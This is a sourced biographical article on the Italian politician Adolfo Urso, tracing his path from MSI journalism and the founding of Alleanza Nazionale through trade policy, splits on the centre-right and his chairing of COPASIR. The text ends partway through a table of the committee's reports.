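# Adolfo Urso: from journalism and Alleanza Nazionale to Minister of Enterprises and Made in Italy

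## Journalism and the founding of Alleanza Nazionale, 1983–2001

Adolfo Urso (born in Padua in 1957) is an Italian journalist and right-wing politician who has been Minister of Enterprises and Made in Italy since 22 October 2022. He earned a sociology degree from the Sapienza University of Rome, worked for right-wing newspapers, and entered Parliament in 1994. Between 1993 and 1995 he coordinated the committee that promoted Alleanza Nazionale (AN), the party that succeeded Italy's main neo-fascist party. He later belonged to four more political groupings.

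| Years | Party | Offices |
|---|---|---|
| to 1995 | Italian Social Movement (MSI) | coordinator of AN's promoting committee, 1993–1995; member of the Chamber of Deputies from April 1994 |
| 1995–2009 | Alleanza Nazionale (AN) | member of the Chamber; deputy minister for foreign trade, 2001–2006 |
| 2009–2010 | People of Freedom (PdL), the merger of AN with Silvio Berlusconi's Forza Italia | member of the Chamber; deputy minister of economic development, again for foreign trade, 2009–2010 |
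| 2010–2011 | Future and Freedom (FLI) | member of the Chamber; left the government in November 2010 |
| 2011–2015 | FareItalia, an association | member of the Chamber until March 2013 |
| since 2015 | Fratelli d'Italia (FdI), Giorgia Meloni's party | senator since March 2018; chair of the parliamentary intelligence committee (COPASIR), June 2021 to October 2022; minister since October 2022 |

The official biography from Urso's ministry, known as MISE until 2022, dates his entry into Fratelli d'Italia to 2013, two years earlier than other accounts do.

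### The party he came from

Followers of Benito Mussolini founded the Italian Social Movement (MSI) on 26 December 1946. According to Meriggi's study of the Italian right, they drew on five small groups, including a railwaymen's union and a circle of veterans. The party's motto, "neither disown nor restore", let members honour the dictatorship without promising to bring it back. For nearly fifty years the other parties kept the MSI out of every coalition. In 1960 a government relied on the MSI's votes, and street protests brought it down. In 1994 The Independent described members who had only recently, and with difficulty, given up wearing black shirts.

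Gianfranco Fini and Silvio Berlusconi ended the MSI's isolation. Fini was the MSI's last leader and AN's first, and later served as foreign minister, deputy prime minister and speaker of the Chamber (La Voce di New York, *Intervista a Gianfranco Fini*, 2015). Berlusconi owned a television and advertising empire and founded his own party, Forza Italia, in 1994. Both benefited from the collapse of the governing parties, which neither had caused. From February 1992, magistrates in Milan uncovered a system of bribes, nicknamed Tangentopoli ("Kickback City"), that ruined the Christian Democrats and Socialists who had governed Italy for decades. *L'età berlusconiana* (Bussoletti, 2015) adds two further causes. The end of the Cold War removed the Christian Democrats' role as a barrier to communism, and referendums in 1991 and 1993 ended the proportional voting on which their power depended. The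 electoral law that followed filled three quarters of the seats in single-member constituencies and favoured parties that joined broad alliances, which gave the MSI, until then rejected as an ally, a strong reason to become acceptable.

### A journalist in the party press

Urso qualified as a professional journalist in 1983 and worked for *Secolo d'Italia*, the MSI's daily. Its newsroom in Rome's Via Milano was also a training ground for party politicians, including Fini, Francesco Storace and Maurizio Gasparri. *Il Sussidiario* reports that Gasparri remained in the paper's management after his election to the Chamber, until 1994.

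Urso seems to have argued for changing the MSI well before there was anything to gain by it. At the party's 1987 congress in Sorrento, four factions competed to choose the successor to Giorgio Almirante, its historic leader. One of them, Proposta Italia, presented a motion under the names Mennitti, Urso and Niccolai. It called for the party to end its "exile" by recognising the legitimacy of republican and antifascist Italy. *A destra nella "Destra Tagliamento"* (Morabito, 2015), a master's thesis on the MSI's last years, describes the motion's tone as almost heretical for the setting. Few delegates supported the motion. Fini won the congress as Almirante's heir, with talk of a "Fascism of the year 2000". The thesis gives only the surname Urso, so the identification is very likely but not certain. If it is right, Urso, then a thirty-year-old journalist, was asking for something close to the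 turn that Fini led in 1995 but still opposed in 1987.

In 1991 and 1992 Urso was deputy director of *Roma*, a Naples daily. He was then editor-in-chief of *L'Italia settimanale* (1993–94) and became director of the magazine *Charta Minuta* in 1994. His biographies list these posts but don't describe what he wrote while he held them.

*L'Italia settimanale* matters most of these for his politics because the weekly was meant to broaden the MSI's support. According to Cavaterra (2022), in *Inventario della serie Alleanza nazionale dell'archivio Gaetano Rasi*, an archivist's guide to the papers of an MSI economist, its founders wanted to attract people from neighbouring circles who had never belonged to the party. Marcello Veneziani, its first director, worked with Urso, Fabio Andriola, Marco Ferrazzoli and Fabio Torriero. Very little of what they wanted in a party was traditional MSI doctrine.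 They had in mind a liberal-conservative, pro-European party, Catholic in inspiration, that would defend the unity of the state at a time when the Northern League, a regionalist party, was making secession sound possible.

### Building the alliance, 1992–1994

The name and the idea came from Domenico Fisichella, a Catholic conservative and political scientist outside the party. The left was discussing a "Democratic Alliance", and in the Rome daily *Il Tempo* on 19 September 1992 he argued that everyone tired of progressivism should start work on a "National Alliance" of liberals, republicans and Catholics. Otherwise, he warned, a whole area of political opinion might vanish.

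Interviewed by Paolozzi (1993) in *Anche noi di destra faremo un'Alleanza*, Fisichella left open what form the alliance would take. It could be a large grouping in which each member party kept its identity, taking in part of the Catholic world and pieces of the Liberal, Republican and Socialist parties. Or it could be the end point of a "structural and cultural" revision of the MSI, which had begun but was not finished. The difference mattered for what came later, because a coalition of equals would have diluted the MSI, while a revision would mostly have renamed it. AN looked like the coalition at first but ended up much closer to the renamed party.

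Giuseppe Tatarella, a veteran leader from Bari known as Pinuccio, was the first in the MSI to see how the proposal could be useful, and Urso was among the people he brought in. Today's party leaders still trace the right's change to Tatarella. *Bari, l'omaggio di La Russa a Tatarella* (Secolo d'Italia, 2026) reports that Senate president Ignazio La Russa paid him this tribute.

Fini moved slowly. His spokesman Storace endorsed the project in the party daily in April 1993, and local "circles" of the alliance began to form. Fisichella joined, as did the journalist Gustavo Selva, General Luigi Ramponi and the economist Pietro Armani, none of them from the MSI. In August Fini was still telling the *Corriere della Sera* that the alliance was a strategy, not a new party. The local elections of late 1993 made the project much bigger. Fini reached the run-off for mayor of Rome, and Berlusconi said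 he would vote for him if he could, but Fini lost with about 47 per cent of the vote. Nineteen MSI candidates became mayors elsewhere.

After that the steps came quickly:

- On 11 December 1993 the MSI's central committee changed the party's name to MSI–Alleanza Nazionale. Fini had just laid flowers at the Fosse Ardeatine, where the Nazis murdered more than 300 people in 1944. As the Jewish Telegraphic Agency's *Leader of Italy's Neo-Fascists Visits Memorial to Nazi Victims* reported, the party was henceforth to think of itself as "not fascist but post-fascist", and almost all the other parties attacked the gesture.
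- On 13 December Urso, as coordinator of the promoting committee, sent out the circular that called the first assembly of the AN circles. The letter survives among the papers that Cavaterra catalogued.
- On 22 January 1994 the alliance held its general constituent assembly.
- In March 1994 it fought the general election beside Forza Italia in the centre and south, and won a share of power. Tatarella became deputy prime minister and Fisichella minister of culture.

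The circular is the best evidence of what Urso did, because it dates from the time and an archivist with no stake in his reputation describes it. It shows him running the outreach effort, the circles through which people could join AN without first joining the MSI. His weekly had the same purpose. In the March election he also won the single-member constituency of Rome Primavalle with 40,072 votes and entered the Chamber of Deputies.

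### The Fiuggi congress

For another year AN was an electoral label for the MSI, which remained the underlying party. The two merged at Fiuggi, east of Rome, in the last week of January 1995, when the MSI held its seventeenth and final congress and AN its first. By then Berlusconi's government had fallen after eight months because the Northern League had left the coalition.

Wakin reported from the hall for the Associated Press, in *Fascism Gets A Face Lift In Italy As Party Sheds Image*, that there were nearly 2,500 delegates. They dropped corporatism, the fascist system of central economic control, and deleted the party charter's call for "continuity" with the Fascist period. They condemned antisemitism and acknowledged antifascism as a necessary step towards Italian democracy. Berlusconi clapped along from the floor, and the former communists of the Democratic Party of the Left sent a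 delegation.

It is unclear who organised the Fiuggi Congress. The ministry's biography calls Urso the "organizer of the Fiuggi Congress". But a former AN deputy from Piedmont, writing in Il Sussidiario thirty years later, says that he personally organised the congress, which he remembers as having almost 4,000 delegates, and opened it as its secretary general. The two claims may describe different jobs, since the coordinator of a promoting committee can prepare a congress politically while someone else handles the hall, the delegates and the order of business. However, both claims come from the men themselves or their offices. Cavaterra's account of the founding credits Urso with the December 1993 assembly but doesn't name an organiser for Fiuggi. The evidence supports little more than calling Urso one of the organisers.

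The dispute over what the congress meant is much older. Those who see a real break point first to the theses the delegates approved, "Pensiamo l'Italia", which accepted antifascism as a democratic value and rejected every form of totalitarianism. The theses also made room for economic liberalism and a federal reform of the state, although the party had always favoured strong central authority. Pino Rauti, a former MSI leader, refused to follow and founded a rival party to continue the MSI tradition. Gaetano Rasi, the economist whose papers Cavaterra catalogued, did follow, but he was a convinced corporatist and later planned to call his history of the AN years "Evolution, involution, eclipse". Neither man would have objected so strongly to a mere change of name. Fini has consistently held that the break was real. In Velvetnews' *25 aprile, il consiglio di Gianfranco Fini a Giorgia Meloni*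 (2023), he urged Meloni to say plainly that the right had fully reckoned with fascism when AN was born.

The political scientist Marco Tarchi called Fiuggi a choice based on opportunism. The timing supports him, since the MSI had opposed the referendum that led to the new electoral law, and within months of losing it was building the wider alliance that the law rewarded. Fabio Rampelli, a senior figure in today's governing party, Fratelli d'Italia, concedes some of this. In remarks published by the party, he describes AN as the product of an electoral opening that followed Tangentopoli. The charge is hard to dismiss as a judgement on the leadership in 1993. It fits Urso less well, assuming that the 1987 motion was his, because there was no such opening in 1987 and he gained nothing from the argument.

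Piero Ignazi, another political scientist, wrote in 1994, before the congress met, that a few statements for easily satisfied audiences would not make anyone post-fascist. The members had to ask themselves what they were now, and whether the antifascists had been right. There was reason to doubt that they would. In a survey at the MSI's 1990 congress, which Morabito cites from Ignazi's work, 46 per cent of the delegates questioned agreed that superior and inferior races exist. But 32 per cent were willing to deal with any party that took an interest in the MSI's proposals, so there was some basis for change. Five years was a short time to change the views of such a membership. When Morabito interviewed eleven former MSI officials from the province of Pordenone in 2015, one who had left for Rauti's party after Fiuggi said that he was a fascist, like his father and mother.

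Later evidence is mixed. At AN's 2002 congress in Bologna, chaired by Fisichella, the left-wing daily l'Unità (2002) reported that the audience responded fervently to a mention of the Flame, the MSI's old symbol. Three years later, in an interview for AN's tenth birthday, l'Unità's *Fisichella* (2005), he granted that the critical revision of the past had perhaps gone more slowly than it might have, but insisted that the party had completed it. At a conference for the thirtieth anniversary in 2025, La Russa praised the Fiuggi theses but denied that there had been a rupture. Adnkronos quotes him comparing the right's history to the links of a single chain. His denial is awkward for anyone who considers Fiuggi a clean break, especially since he has led AN himself. Ignazi's view that the leaders changed the doctrine in a weekend while the members took much longer, where they changed at all,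 seems to fit this evidence best.

Urso attended the same conference. The Adnkronos report lists him with Fini among those present and includes remarks by La Russa and others, but none by Urso. He worked for the turn from the start, and his view of it has to be inferred from that.

### Opposition, 1996–2001

The early election of April 1996 went badly for the centre-right. Urso stood again in Primavalle and lost with 34,966 votes, about 5,100 fewer than two years before. He still returned to Parliament, because the electoral law filled a quarter of the Chamber from party lists and AN had also put him on its list in the Lazio 2 district.

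AN then spent five years in opposition, competing for much of that time with Berlusconi as well as the left. Bussoletti treats 1999 as the year that decided the contest with Berlusconi. AN had promoted a referendum to abolish the remaining proportional seats, but it failed. Forza Italia won that year's European elections, and Fini's attempt to establish himself independently of Berlusconi was over. From then on, AN was the junior partner in an alliance whose terms Berlusconi could dictate.

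Urso's part in these years is thinly documented. The ministry's biography lists no party post for him between Fiuggi and 2008, and of his time in Parliament it records only that he was a member. Other people handled AN's economic policy, the field in which he would later make his career. Rasi ran the party's economic department from 1995, and by early 1997 Manlio Contento was coordinating its economic line. Rasi had also turned down the foreign trade ministry in January 1995, when Lamberto Dini was forming a government, and he kept the files on a World Trade Organization mission in 1999 and 2000. Rasi gave up his seat in March 2001 to join the data protection authority. In that spring's general election Urso moved from Lazio to the Veneto, won a seat there on AN's list, and took charge of foreign trade in Berlusconi's new government.

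## Foreign trade, Farefuturo and the break with Berlusconi, 2001–2018

Urso was deputy minister for foreign trade from 2001 to 2006. The outgoing centre-left government had legislated to fold the foreign trade ministry into the industry ministry, which became the Ministry of Productive Activities, and the change took effect as Berlusconi came in. The trade officials stayed in their old building on the edge of Rome, which still had a large "Ministry of Foreign Trade" sign in 2005. They formally answered to the minister of productive activities, but Urso often acted on his own, according to US Embassy Rome's *Italy's Passive Approach to Trade Policy* (2005), a confidential cable that WikiLeaks later published. He took up the same brief when Berlusconi returned to power in 2008, first as undersecretary and then, in 2009 and 2010, as deputy minister again.

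### What Rome could decide

Italy doesn't set its own tariffs. The European Commission negotiates for all the member states in the World Trade Organization (WTO) and reports back to a committee of their officials. The Camera dei deputati, Italy's lower house, heard Urso in February 2009 during an inquiry into the WTO. Its final report, *Problemi e le prospettive del commercio internazionale verso la riforma dell'OMC* (2010), asked for more openness about how the Commission chose its positions. An Italian trade official could press the Commission and spend money on promoting exports, and Italy had a vote when governments decided on a duty.

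The Northern League, a partner in the governing coalition, wanted to ignore that limit. In March 2005 it threatened to block a decree on competitiveness unless it included customs barriers against Chinese goods. L'Unità (2005) quoted Urso as replying that it was "absolutely certain" that the decree would contain nothing on duties, so the League would have to back down. Treasury officials added that Italy could not legally impose duties alone. Urso did not oppose duties as such, and days earlier he and his minister, Antonio Marzano, had announced that Italy would ask the Commission for protection against Chinese textiles.

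Trade promotion was the part of Urso's job that Rome controlled, and he handled one substantial law on it. The Italian Parliament's *Legge 31 marzo 2005, n. 56* (2005) provided for single desks abroad, the "Sportelli Italia", to coordinate the bodies that helped Italian firms in foreign markets. Italy had separate agencies for trade promotion, investment abroad and export credit. The law also let the government reorganise such bodies by decree, but it left the harder decisions, such as which agencies to merge or cut, for later. The bill had gone to Parliament in October 2003, as the Camera dei deputati's *Misure per l'internazionalizzazione delle imprese* (2003) records, and took almost eighteen months to pass.

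### The letter to Mandelson

In mid-August 2005 Urso wrote to Peter Mandelson, the EU trade commissioner, to ask for provisional anti-dumping duties on Chinese shoes by the autumn. Without them, he wrote, the European shoe industry "now appears destined to disappear". Agence Europe reported the letter in *Italy calls for antidumping measures* (2005). An anti-dumping duty is an import duty on goods sold abroad below their normal value, usually their price at home. A provisional duty applies while the investigation continues.

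Urso wanted quick action because the case was already open. A European manufacturers' confederation had complained on 30 May on behalf of 814 companies, and the Commission had started its investigation on 7 July. The Commission published the figures, which cover only shoes with leather uppers, the following spring in *Commission Regulation (EC) No 553/2006* (2006).

| | 2001 | 2004 | April 2004 to March 2005 |
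|---|---|---|---|
| Imports from China (million pairs) | 12.8 | 26.8 | 53.5 |
| Average price, China (euros) | 12.4 | 7.5 | 7.5 |
| Imports from Vietnam (million pairs) | 41.2 | 81.0 | 81.5 |
| Average price, Vietnam (euros) | 12.5 | 9.8 | 9.7 |
| Share of the EU market, both countries | 9.2% | 18.7% | 22.8% |
| Jobs in leather shoemaking, six EU countries | 238,018 | 201,174 | 194,579 |

The last two columns overlap by nine months, so the difference between them comes from one quarter. In the first three months of 2005 China sent nearly 27 million more pairs than in the same months of 2004, about as many as in the whole of 2004. EU import quotas on some Chinese shoes had ended on 1 January. Importers argued that firms had simply held back shipments in late 2004 to avoid the quotas, and this objection has some merit for China alone. The Commission replied that imports had been rising since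 2001 and that Vietnam had never been under the quotas. The Commission seems to have been right about the longer trend. Chinese prices had already fallen by about 40 per cent before the quotas ended.

Whether the shoes counted as "dumped" depended partly on how the Commission set their normal value. State intervention can distort domestic prices in China and Vietnam, so the Commission also collected data from three Brazilian shoemakers to use for any exporter that could not show it worked under market conditions. It found that Chinese shoes undercut comparable European ones by 12.8 per cent.

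The figures used in the Italian debate were more alarming. In a question published by the Camera dei deputati in February 2005, two deputies described an industry of 7,300 firms and 103,500 workers facing Chinese shoes at an average of under three euros a pair. That average included shoes of every material, although only leather shoes were at issue in Brussels. The manufacturers' association put Chinese leather shoes at 10.38 euros a pair, according to l'Unità.

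The association's figures for January to May 2005, just before Urso's letter, were more mixed than the letter suggested. Italian shoe exports had fallen by 14.4 per cent in quantity but only 4.3 per cent in value, as l'Unità (2005) reported, so the losses were mostly in cheaper shoes. Imports were roughly at the previous year's record level, and China was taking share from India and Indonesia. A duty might therefore have sent some orders back to India instead of to Italian factories, as importers objected. The Commission answered that nobody could predict how far orders would shift, and that it could also act against other countries if they dumped. Italian shoe exports to the United States had fallen by 30 per cent, which a European duty could not address.

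The crisis was nonetheless real. In March 2006, l'Unità reported that the Italian leather and footwear trade had lost 8,540 jobs and 820 companies over 2005. Still, the industry that was "destined to disappear" ended 2005 with a trade surplus of more than three billion euros.

Retailers and importers objected mostly on price, expecting consumers to pay for the duties. The Commission estimated the cost at about one euro a pair, assuming importers, retailers and consumers shared it equally. It argued more convincingly that shoppers had seen little of the benefit from cheap imports, since import prices for footwear had fallen by more than 20 per cent since 2001 while shop prices had risen slightly. It accepted the price argument for children's shoes, which wear out or become too small three or four times as fast as adults' shoes, and exempted them from the provisional duties.

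### What the EU did

No duties came into force that autumn. Urso met Mandelson on 8 March 2006, with the shoe proposals and origin labelling on the agenda, according to a European Commission notice (2006). By then the plan had little support. The Italian manufacturers called it "totally ineffective", as Leatherbiz reported in *ANCI makes new appeal to Mandelson over footwear imports* (2006), while Italian centre-left members of the European Parliament thought duties useless and wanted origin labelling. In an advisory committee, only three member states backed the proposal, ten opposed it and eleven abstained, according to Leathermag. Italy was among those asking for higher rates.

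Mandelson went ahead, and duties on Chinese leather shoes began on 7 April at 4 per cent and were to rise in steps to 19.4 per cent, China Daily (2006) reported. Urso got what he had asked for, but about six months late and in a weaker form than Italy wanted.

Urso was out of office by the more important vote, on definitive duties, because Berlusconi had lost the April election. Romano Prodi's centre-left government had to win the duties instead. In August, a free-trade group led by Sweden had a majority of 14 against them. Italy then lobbied at a high level, and France proposed cutting the term from five years to two, which Mallinder, in *European Voice*, credited with turning the result. On 4 October nine states voted for the duties, twelve voted against, and four abstained. Abstentions counted as support, so the measure passed by one vote. The duties were 16.5 per cent for most Chinese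 shoes and 10 per cent for Vietnamese ones. In The Independent's *Europe imposes two-year tariff on shoes from China*, the British Retail Consortium wondered about "murky deals", and the trade consultant Emma Ormond warned Italy to use the time, or the argument would start again in two years.

In September 2008 member states voted 15 to 12 against prolonging the anti-dumping duties on Chinese and Vietnamese shoes, in a non-binding vote reported in The Financial Express's *EU members reject duties on Chinese, Vietnamese shoes* (2008). The duties stayed in force during a review, and in 2009 Urso defended them again to Mandelson's successor, Catherine Ashton. He told her the decision must be a technical one about whether or not there was dumping. "We are against protectionism", he said in Blitz Quotidiano's *La commissione Ue potrebbe eliminare i dazi sulle calzature cinesi*. In the same article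 he noted that 21 per cent of the European companies protected by anti-dumping duties were Italian, and claimed, without giving a calculation, that unfair competition would have eliminated a hundred thousand jobs without the duties. The Council of the European Union renewed the shoe duties that December.

### Selling to China at the same time

While Urso was asking for protection from China, Italian trade officials were also trying to get more firms to go there. In 2004 they ran a year of events, the "Marco Polo Project", to encourage investment. That December President Carlo Azeglio Ciampi went to China with about 200 business representatives and signed eight commercial agreements. The state agency SIMEST ranked China first among its priorities and put more than 40 million euros a year into projects there. These details come from another leaked cable, US Embassy Rome's *Italy's Trade and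 Investment Relations with China* (2005). It also reports that between 1999 and 2004 Italian exports to China grew from 1.8 to 4.4 billion euros and imports from 5.0 to 11.8 billion, leaving a deficit of 7.4 billion.

The two policies were easier to combine than they sound. More than half of what Italy sold to China was machinery, and the firms that made it had good reason to want the market open. Shoemakers and weavers, who competed with China on price, wanted Chinese imports blocked or at least slowed. A deputy minister for trade had to answer to both groups. In February 2005 the government's national trade conference leaned towards the second, and a week later Urso and Marzano were talking about a "predatory invasion" of Chinese textiles. Jessica Alvarez, the embassy intern who drafted the cable, expected "much smoke and noise, but little action" because EU rules left Italy so little room.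 Her prediction described the League's campaign fairly well, but it proved wrong on shoes within a year.

### Cancún, and the embassy's verdict

Two years earlier Urso's office had faced a much larger negotiation, the Doha Round of WTO talks, which began in 2001 with a promise of attention to poorer countries. The talks broke down at Cancún in September 2003. Many blamed the EU, which had insisted on negotiating four new subjects together, including investment and competition. US Embassy Rome's *Italian Views on WTO Ministerial in Cancun* (2003) records that Urso's senior adviser, Federico Eichberg, and the ministry's director for trade agreements, Amedeo Teti, rejected this when they met US diplomats on 8 October. They blamed the G-20, then a group of middle-income countries led by Brazil and India. They also thought campaigning organisations had too much influence over the poorest delegations.

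Eichberg's account of Urso's next aims was more conciliatory. It included putting cotton subsidies, the grievance of several west African countries, high on the agricultural agenda and carrying out the agreement on access to medicines. Teti added that Urso was even considering bringing some of the campaigning groups closer to the ministry.

The Chamber's 2010 inquiry gives a different explanation. Earlier rounds had worked because the United States and the EU agreed first and everyone else followed, but this method failed badly at Cancún. The inquiry's account seems better, since Eichberg and Teti were still defending the joint US–EU framework on agriculture a month after other countries had treated it as a diktat.

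John Finkbeiner, who drafted the embassy's 2005 assessment after three years as its trade officer, thought Urso an accomplished politician and well disposed to Washington, but criticised him as passive in Brussels and "often unrealistic". His main example was from May 2003, when the Americans came to discuss a dispute over genetically modified crops. Urso proposed a "grand bargain" that would settle it in parallel with disputes over steel, corporate tax and several other issues. He said he would take the proposal to Berlusconi and the head of the WTO, but the embassy suspected that he never did.

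Most of the inaction that US Embassy Rome complained about concerned causes Washington wanted Italy to take up, including a quicker end to the dispute over subsidies to Boeing and Airbus. The same cable describes Urso as aggressive and consistent in protecting regional food names such as Parma ham, an issue on which Italy and the United States disagreed. Finkbeiner also conceded that Italian passivity predated Urso. The criticism that still holds is about Italy's influence. At Cancún, when Italians feared that the Commission would trade away the food names, senior officials in Berlusconi's office contacted the White House instead of relying on Italy's own influence in Brussels.

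The embassy noted "uncharacteristic vigor" on Chinese textiles and attributed it partly to competition with the League for votes. That plausibly explains the timing, but nearly every Italian party wanted the Commission to act by then, and Urso was still making the same case in 2009, long after the League's 2005 campaign.

### Farefuturo and the quarrel in the PdL

Fini launched the Farefuturo foundation in 2007, during the centre-right's two years in opposition, to give the right a place to debate ideas outside the party. He chaired it and Urso was its secretary-general. *Charta Minuta*, the magazine Urso had directed since 1994, became its journal, and the foundation also had a more outspoken online magazine. In April 2009 the political scientist Sofia Ventura used the online magazine to attack Berlusconi's party, the People of Freedom (PdL), for considering television showgirls as candidates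 for the European Parliament. Fini's foundation was therefore publishing criticism of Berlusconi, his co-founder in the PdL, only a month after AN had merged into the party.

By 2010 Fini, now speaker of the Chamber, openly disagreed with Berlusconi on justice, immigration and how the party was run. On 29 July the PdL's leadership declared his positions incompatible with its principles. Berlusconi argued that Fini had already left the majority by using the speaker's office to attack it. Fini replied that the PdL had expelled him without a hearing for dissent that a democratic party ought to tolerate. His followers formed separate groups in Parliament under the name Future and Freedom (FLI), and Urso joined them while remaining deputy minister.

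Berlusconi then appealed to the moderates among them to come back. Blitz Quotidiano reported that Urso, one of those he had in mind, told the *Corriere della Sera* that the appeal made him smile and that "the right can't be bought". Urso insisted that he was loyal to the voters, to Fini and to Berlusconi, and that those who shut Fini out had broken faith. He still wanted an agreement with the PdL that would let the government finish its term.

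That middle position lasted until November. Fini wanted Berlusconi to step down and then build a wider coalition that could include the Union of the Centre, a Catholic party then in opposition. Berlusconi refused, and on 15 November Urso resigned with Andrea Ronchi, Roberto Menia, Antonio Buonfiglio and Giuseppe Maria Reina, who belonged to a small Sicilian autonomist party. A month later Berlusconi survived a confidence vote by 314 to 311.

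### FareItalia, 2011–2013

With the government still in office, FLI moved towards an alliance with the centrists, separate from both left and right, which Urso had never asked for. In April 2011 he, Ronchi and Giuseppe Scalia founded FareItalia, at first as a moderate current inside FLI opposed to the party's harsher critics of Berlusconi, such as Italo Bocchino and Fabio Granata. Soon afterwards Urso appeared with the PdL senator Gaetano Quagliariello at a conference held by Farefuturo and Magna Charta, a foundation close to the PdL. When reporters asked whether he was going to join the PdL, he answered "Absolutely not", according to Blitz Quotidiano, but added that he believed firmly in a two-bloc system and wanted to rebuild the centre-right through open primaries.

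Urso left FLI, Fini's party, on 9 July 2011 with Ronchi and Scalia. His denial was accurate in the narrow sense that he didn't rejoin the PdL, but FareItalia then worked as an outside faction of it. Farefuturo, the foundation Fini had created to renew the right, also stayed with Urso, who later became its chair.

Urso left the government with Fini in November and had broken with him by the following July, which looks bad and which opponents could call a return to the winning side. But in both years his stated aim was a single centre-right that included Fini's people. Nor did he benefit from the return. At its height FareItalia had four deputies, two senators and a member of the European Parliament, and the PdL put none of them on its lists for the 2013 general election. Urso left the Chamber in March 2013 after nineteen years.

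### Outside Parliament and into Fratelli d'Italia

He spent the next five years without a seat, his longest such period since 1994. He continued to lead FareItalia and Farefuturo, and used his trade experience at Italy World Services, a consultancy for companies expanding abroad.

Fratelli d'Italia (FdI) was only a few months old when he lost his seat; Giorgia Meloni and others had left the PdL to found it in December 2012. Accounts of when Urso joined range from 2013 to 2015, and they probably describe different steps:

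- In the autumn of 2013 FdI opened a forum, Officina per l'Italia, to draw in other groups on the right. This is the likeliest basis for the date in the ministry's biography.
- In March 2014, when the party held a congress at Fiuggi, he joined it publicly. From then on he sided with Meloni.
- Accounts that choose 2015 treat him as belonging to FareItalia until then, so the date seems to mark the end of the association as his political home.

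March 2014 is the best single answer, because it is the earliest date at which he took the party's side in public.

FdI's politics differed from those of FareItalia, which had wanted to unite the Italian parties aligned with the European People's Party, the mainstream centre-right family in Brussels. In 2014 FdI was national-conservative and campaigned against the euro. But most of its people came from AN, so Urso was rejoining colleagues he had known for decades. In the general election of March 2018, FdI took a little over 4 per cent of the vote, and Urso won a Senate seat for it in the Veneto, which he had represented in the Chamber from 2001 to 2013.

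## Chairing the parliamentary intelligence committee, 2021–2022

In the Senate, Urso headed FdI's department for business and was vice-chair of the Parliamentary Committee for the Security of the Republic (COPASIR), which oversees Italy's intelligence services. Both jobs involved relations with China. On 23 March 2019, during a visit by Xi Jinping, Giuseppe Conte's government signed a memorandum of understanding on the Belt and Road Initiative, China's programme of infrastructure investment abroad. The government was a coalition of the Five Star Movement and Matteo Salvini's Lega, formerly the Northern League. Urso at one point called the memorandum a treaty, although it was not legally binding.

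He set out his objections in a statement published by Fratelli d'Italia hours before the signing. He thought it wrong for the text to mention the strategic sectors of energy, space and telecommunications, and he wanted to know who would hold the "keys" to Italian ports. He also feared that the text's bilateral forums for disputes might keep Italy from using EU and WTO remedies against unfair competition. He cited the anti-dumping duties on shoes as proof of those remedies' value.

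The last objection was the weakest, because a non-binding text signed in Rome could not change the EU's anti-dumping procedure. Urso had a stronger case on telecommunications. The government itself had just extended its "golden power", the right to block or set conditions on deals in strategic sectors, to 5G networks. Urso welcomed this but said foreign buyers could still acquire high-technology firms. He also complained that nobody knew the government's position on several EU plans, including one to make Europe a world power in artificial intelligence.

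### The committee and its rules

Law 124 of 2007 created COPASIR to check, "systematically and continuously", that the intelligence services respect the constitution and the law and act only in the interest of the Republic. The Speakers of the two chambers appoint its five deputies and five senators in proportion to the size of the parliamentary groups, but must give the majority and the opposition equal numbers. The members elect the chair by secret ballot, and the chair must come from the opposition. Caramaschi writes in *La sicurezza della Repubblica alla prova delle regole legislative* that scholars of parliamentary law know of no other Italian oversight committee whose chair is reserved for the opposition by statute rather than by parliamentary rules or custom.

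The committee can question the prime minister, the ministers concerned with security and the heads of the agencies, and ask them for documents. Those asked may refuse if an answer would endanger sources, current operations or relations with other states. If the committee insists, the prime minister decides. The committee also gives opinions on the services' budgets and regulations and checks their secret funds. Its meetings and papers are secret unless it decides otherwise, so its published reports are almost the only way for outsiders to judge its work.

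### The dispute over the chair

Raffaele Volpi of the Lega became chair in October 2019, when his party was in opposition. Urso, or at least his party, had also wanted him to have the post, and Affaritaliani quoted Ignazio La Russa as saying that Urso had the same right to it as Volpi. In February 2021 Mario Draghi formed a government with the support of almost every party, including the Lega. That left FdI as the only opposition group, with 20 senators and 36 deputies, about 6 per cent of each chamber. FdI claimed the chair, but Volpi remained in the post.

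The Lega relied on the precedent of Massimo D'Alema, who stayed on as chair in November 2011 when his Democratic Party moved from opposition to supporting Mario Monti's government. "I'm doing what D'Alema did", Volpi said. But D'Alema had first offered to give up the chair, and every group, including the opposition, had asked him to stay, whereas in 2021 the opposition was asking for the post.

A more recent case supported FdI's position. Lorenzo Guerini, also a Democrat, resigned as chair in September 2019 when his party entered government, and Volpi was elected to fill the vacancy. But Guerini was about to become defence minister, so his resignation does not prove that he thought the law required it.

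The Speakers, Elisabetta Casellati and Roberto Fico, replied on 6 April. They agreed that the committee no longer matched the law, but Consulta Online's *I Presidenti delle Camere rispondono al Presidente del Copasir* (2021) records that they concluded they could not impose resignations, remove members or dissolve the committee. Only an agreement between the parties could give FdI the chair, and the committee could keep working in the meantime. As Caramaschi explains, they read the rules on parity and the chair as applying when Parliament first forms the committee, because the law does not provide for renewing it later.

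This left FdI with a right that nobody would enforce. Many jurists and political scientists protested in an open letter on 20 April. The only precedent for stronger action was from 2009, when the Speakers replaced the whole committee overseeing public broadcasting after its members deserted it over a disputed chair. One of those Speakers was Gianfranco Fini, then Urso's leader. COPASIR, by contrast, was still meeting, so the same justification did not apply.

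That changed on 20 May, when the four Democratic and Five Star members announced that they would stop attending until the question of the chair was settled. Volpi and his party colleague Paolo Arrigoni resigned within hours. Salvini then demanded that every other member resign so that the Speakers could rebuild the committee with equal numbers on each side. Taken literally, his demand would have given FdI half the seats, and the other parties refused. Affaritaliani reported that Salvini was vetoing Urso's candidacy.

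The committee elected Urso anyway on 9 June 2021. As its only opposition member, he needed votes from parties in Draghi's majority to win. FdI never got parity. The committee's list of January 2022 shows Urso and nine members from parties that supported the government, again including Volpi and Arrigoni.

FdI had the better claim to the chair, because the rule exists to stop a government from supervising itself. The rule had practical importance here, since Caramaschi notes that the committee's files included the inquiry into alleged Russian funding of the Lega, the party that was refusing to give up the chair. The case for parity was much weaker, because a group with 6 per cent of Parliament could hardly claim half of a committee meant to represent all of it.

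### Eight reports

The committee met 131 times and held 104 hearings between Urso's election and August 2022. It sent Parliament eight of the twelve reports it produced in that legislature.

| Approved | Subject | Rapporteurs |
|---|---|---|
| 21 October 2021 | Secret contracts and the hire of wiretapping systems | Castiello, Vito |
| 26 October 2021 | Jihadist radicalisation | Dieni, Borghi |
| 13 January 2022 | Energy security | Dieni |
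| 9 February 2022 | Activity since January 2021 | Urso |
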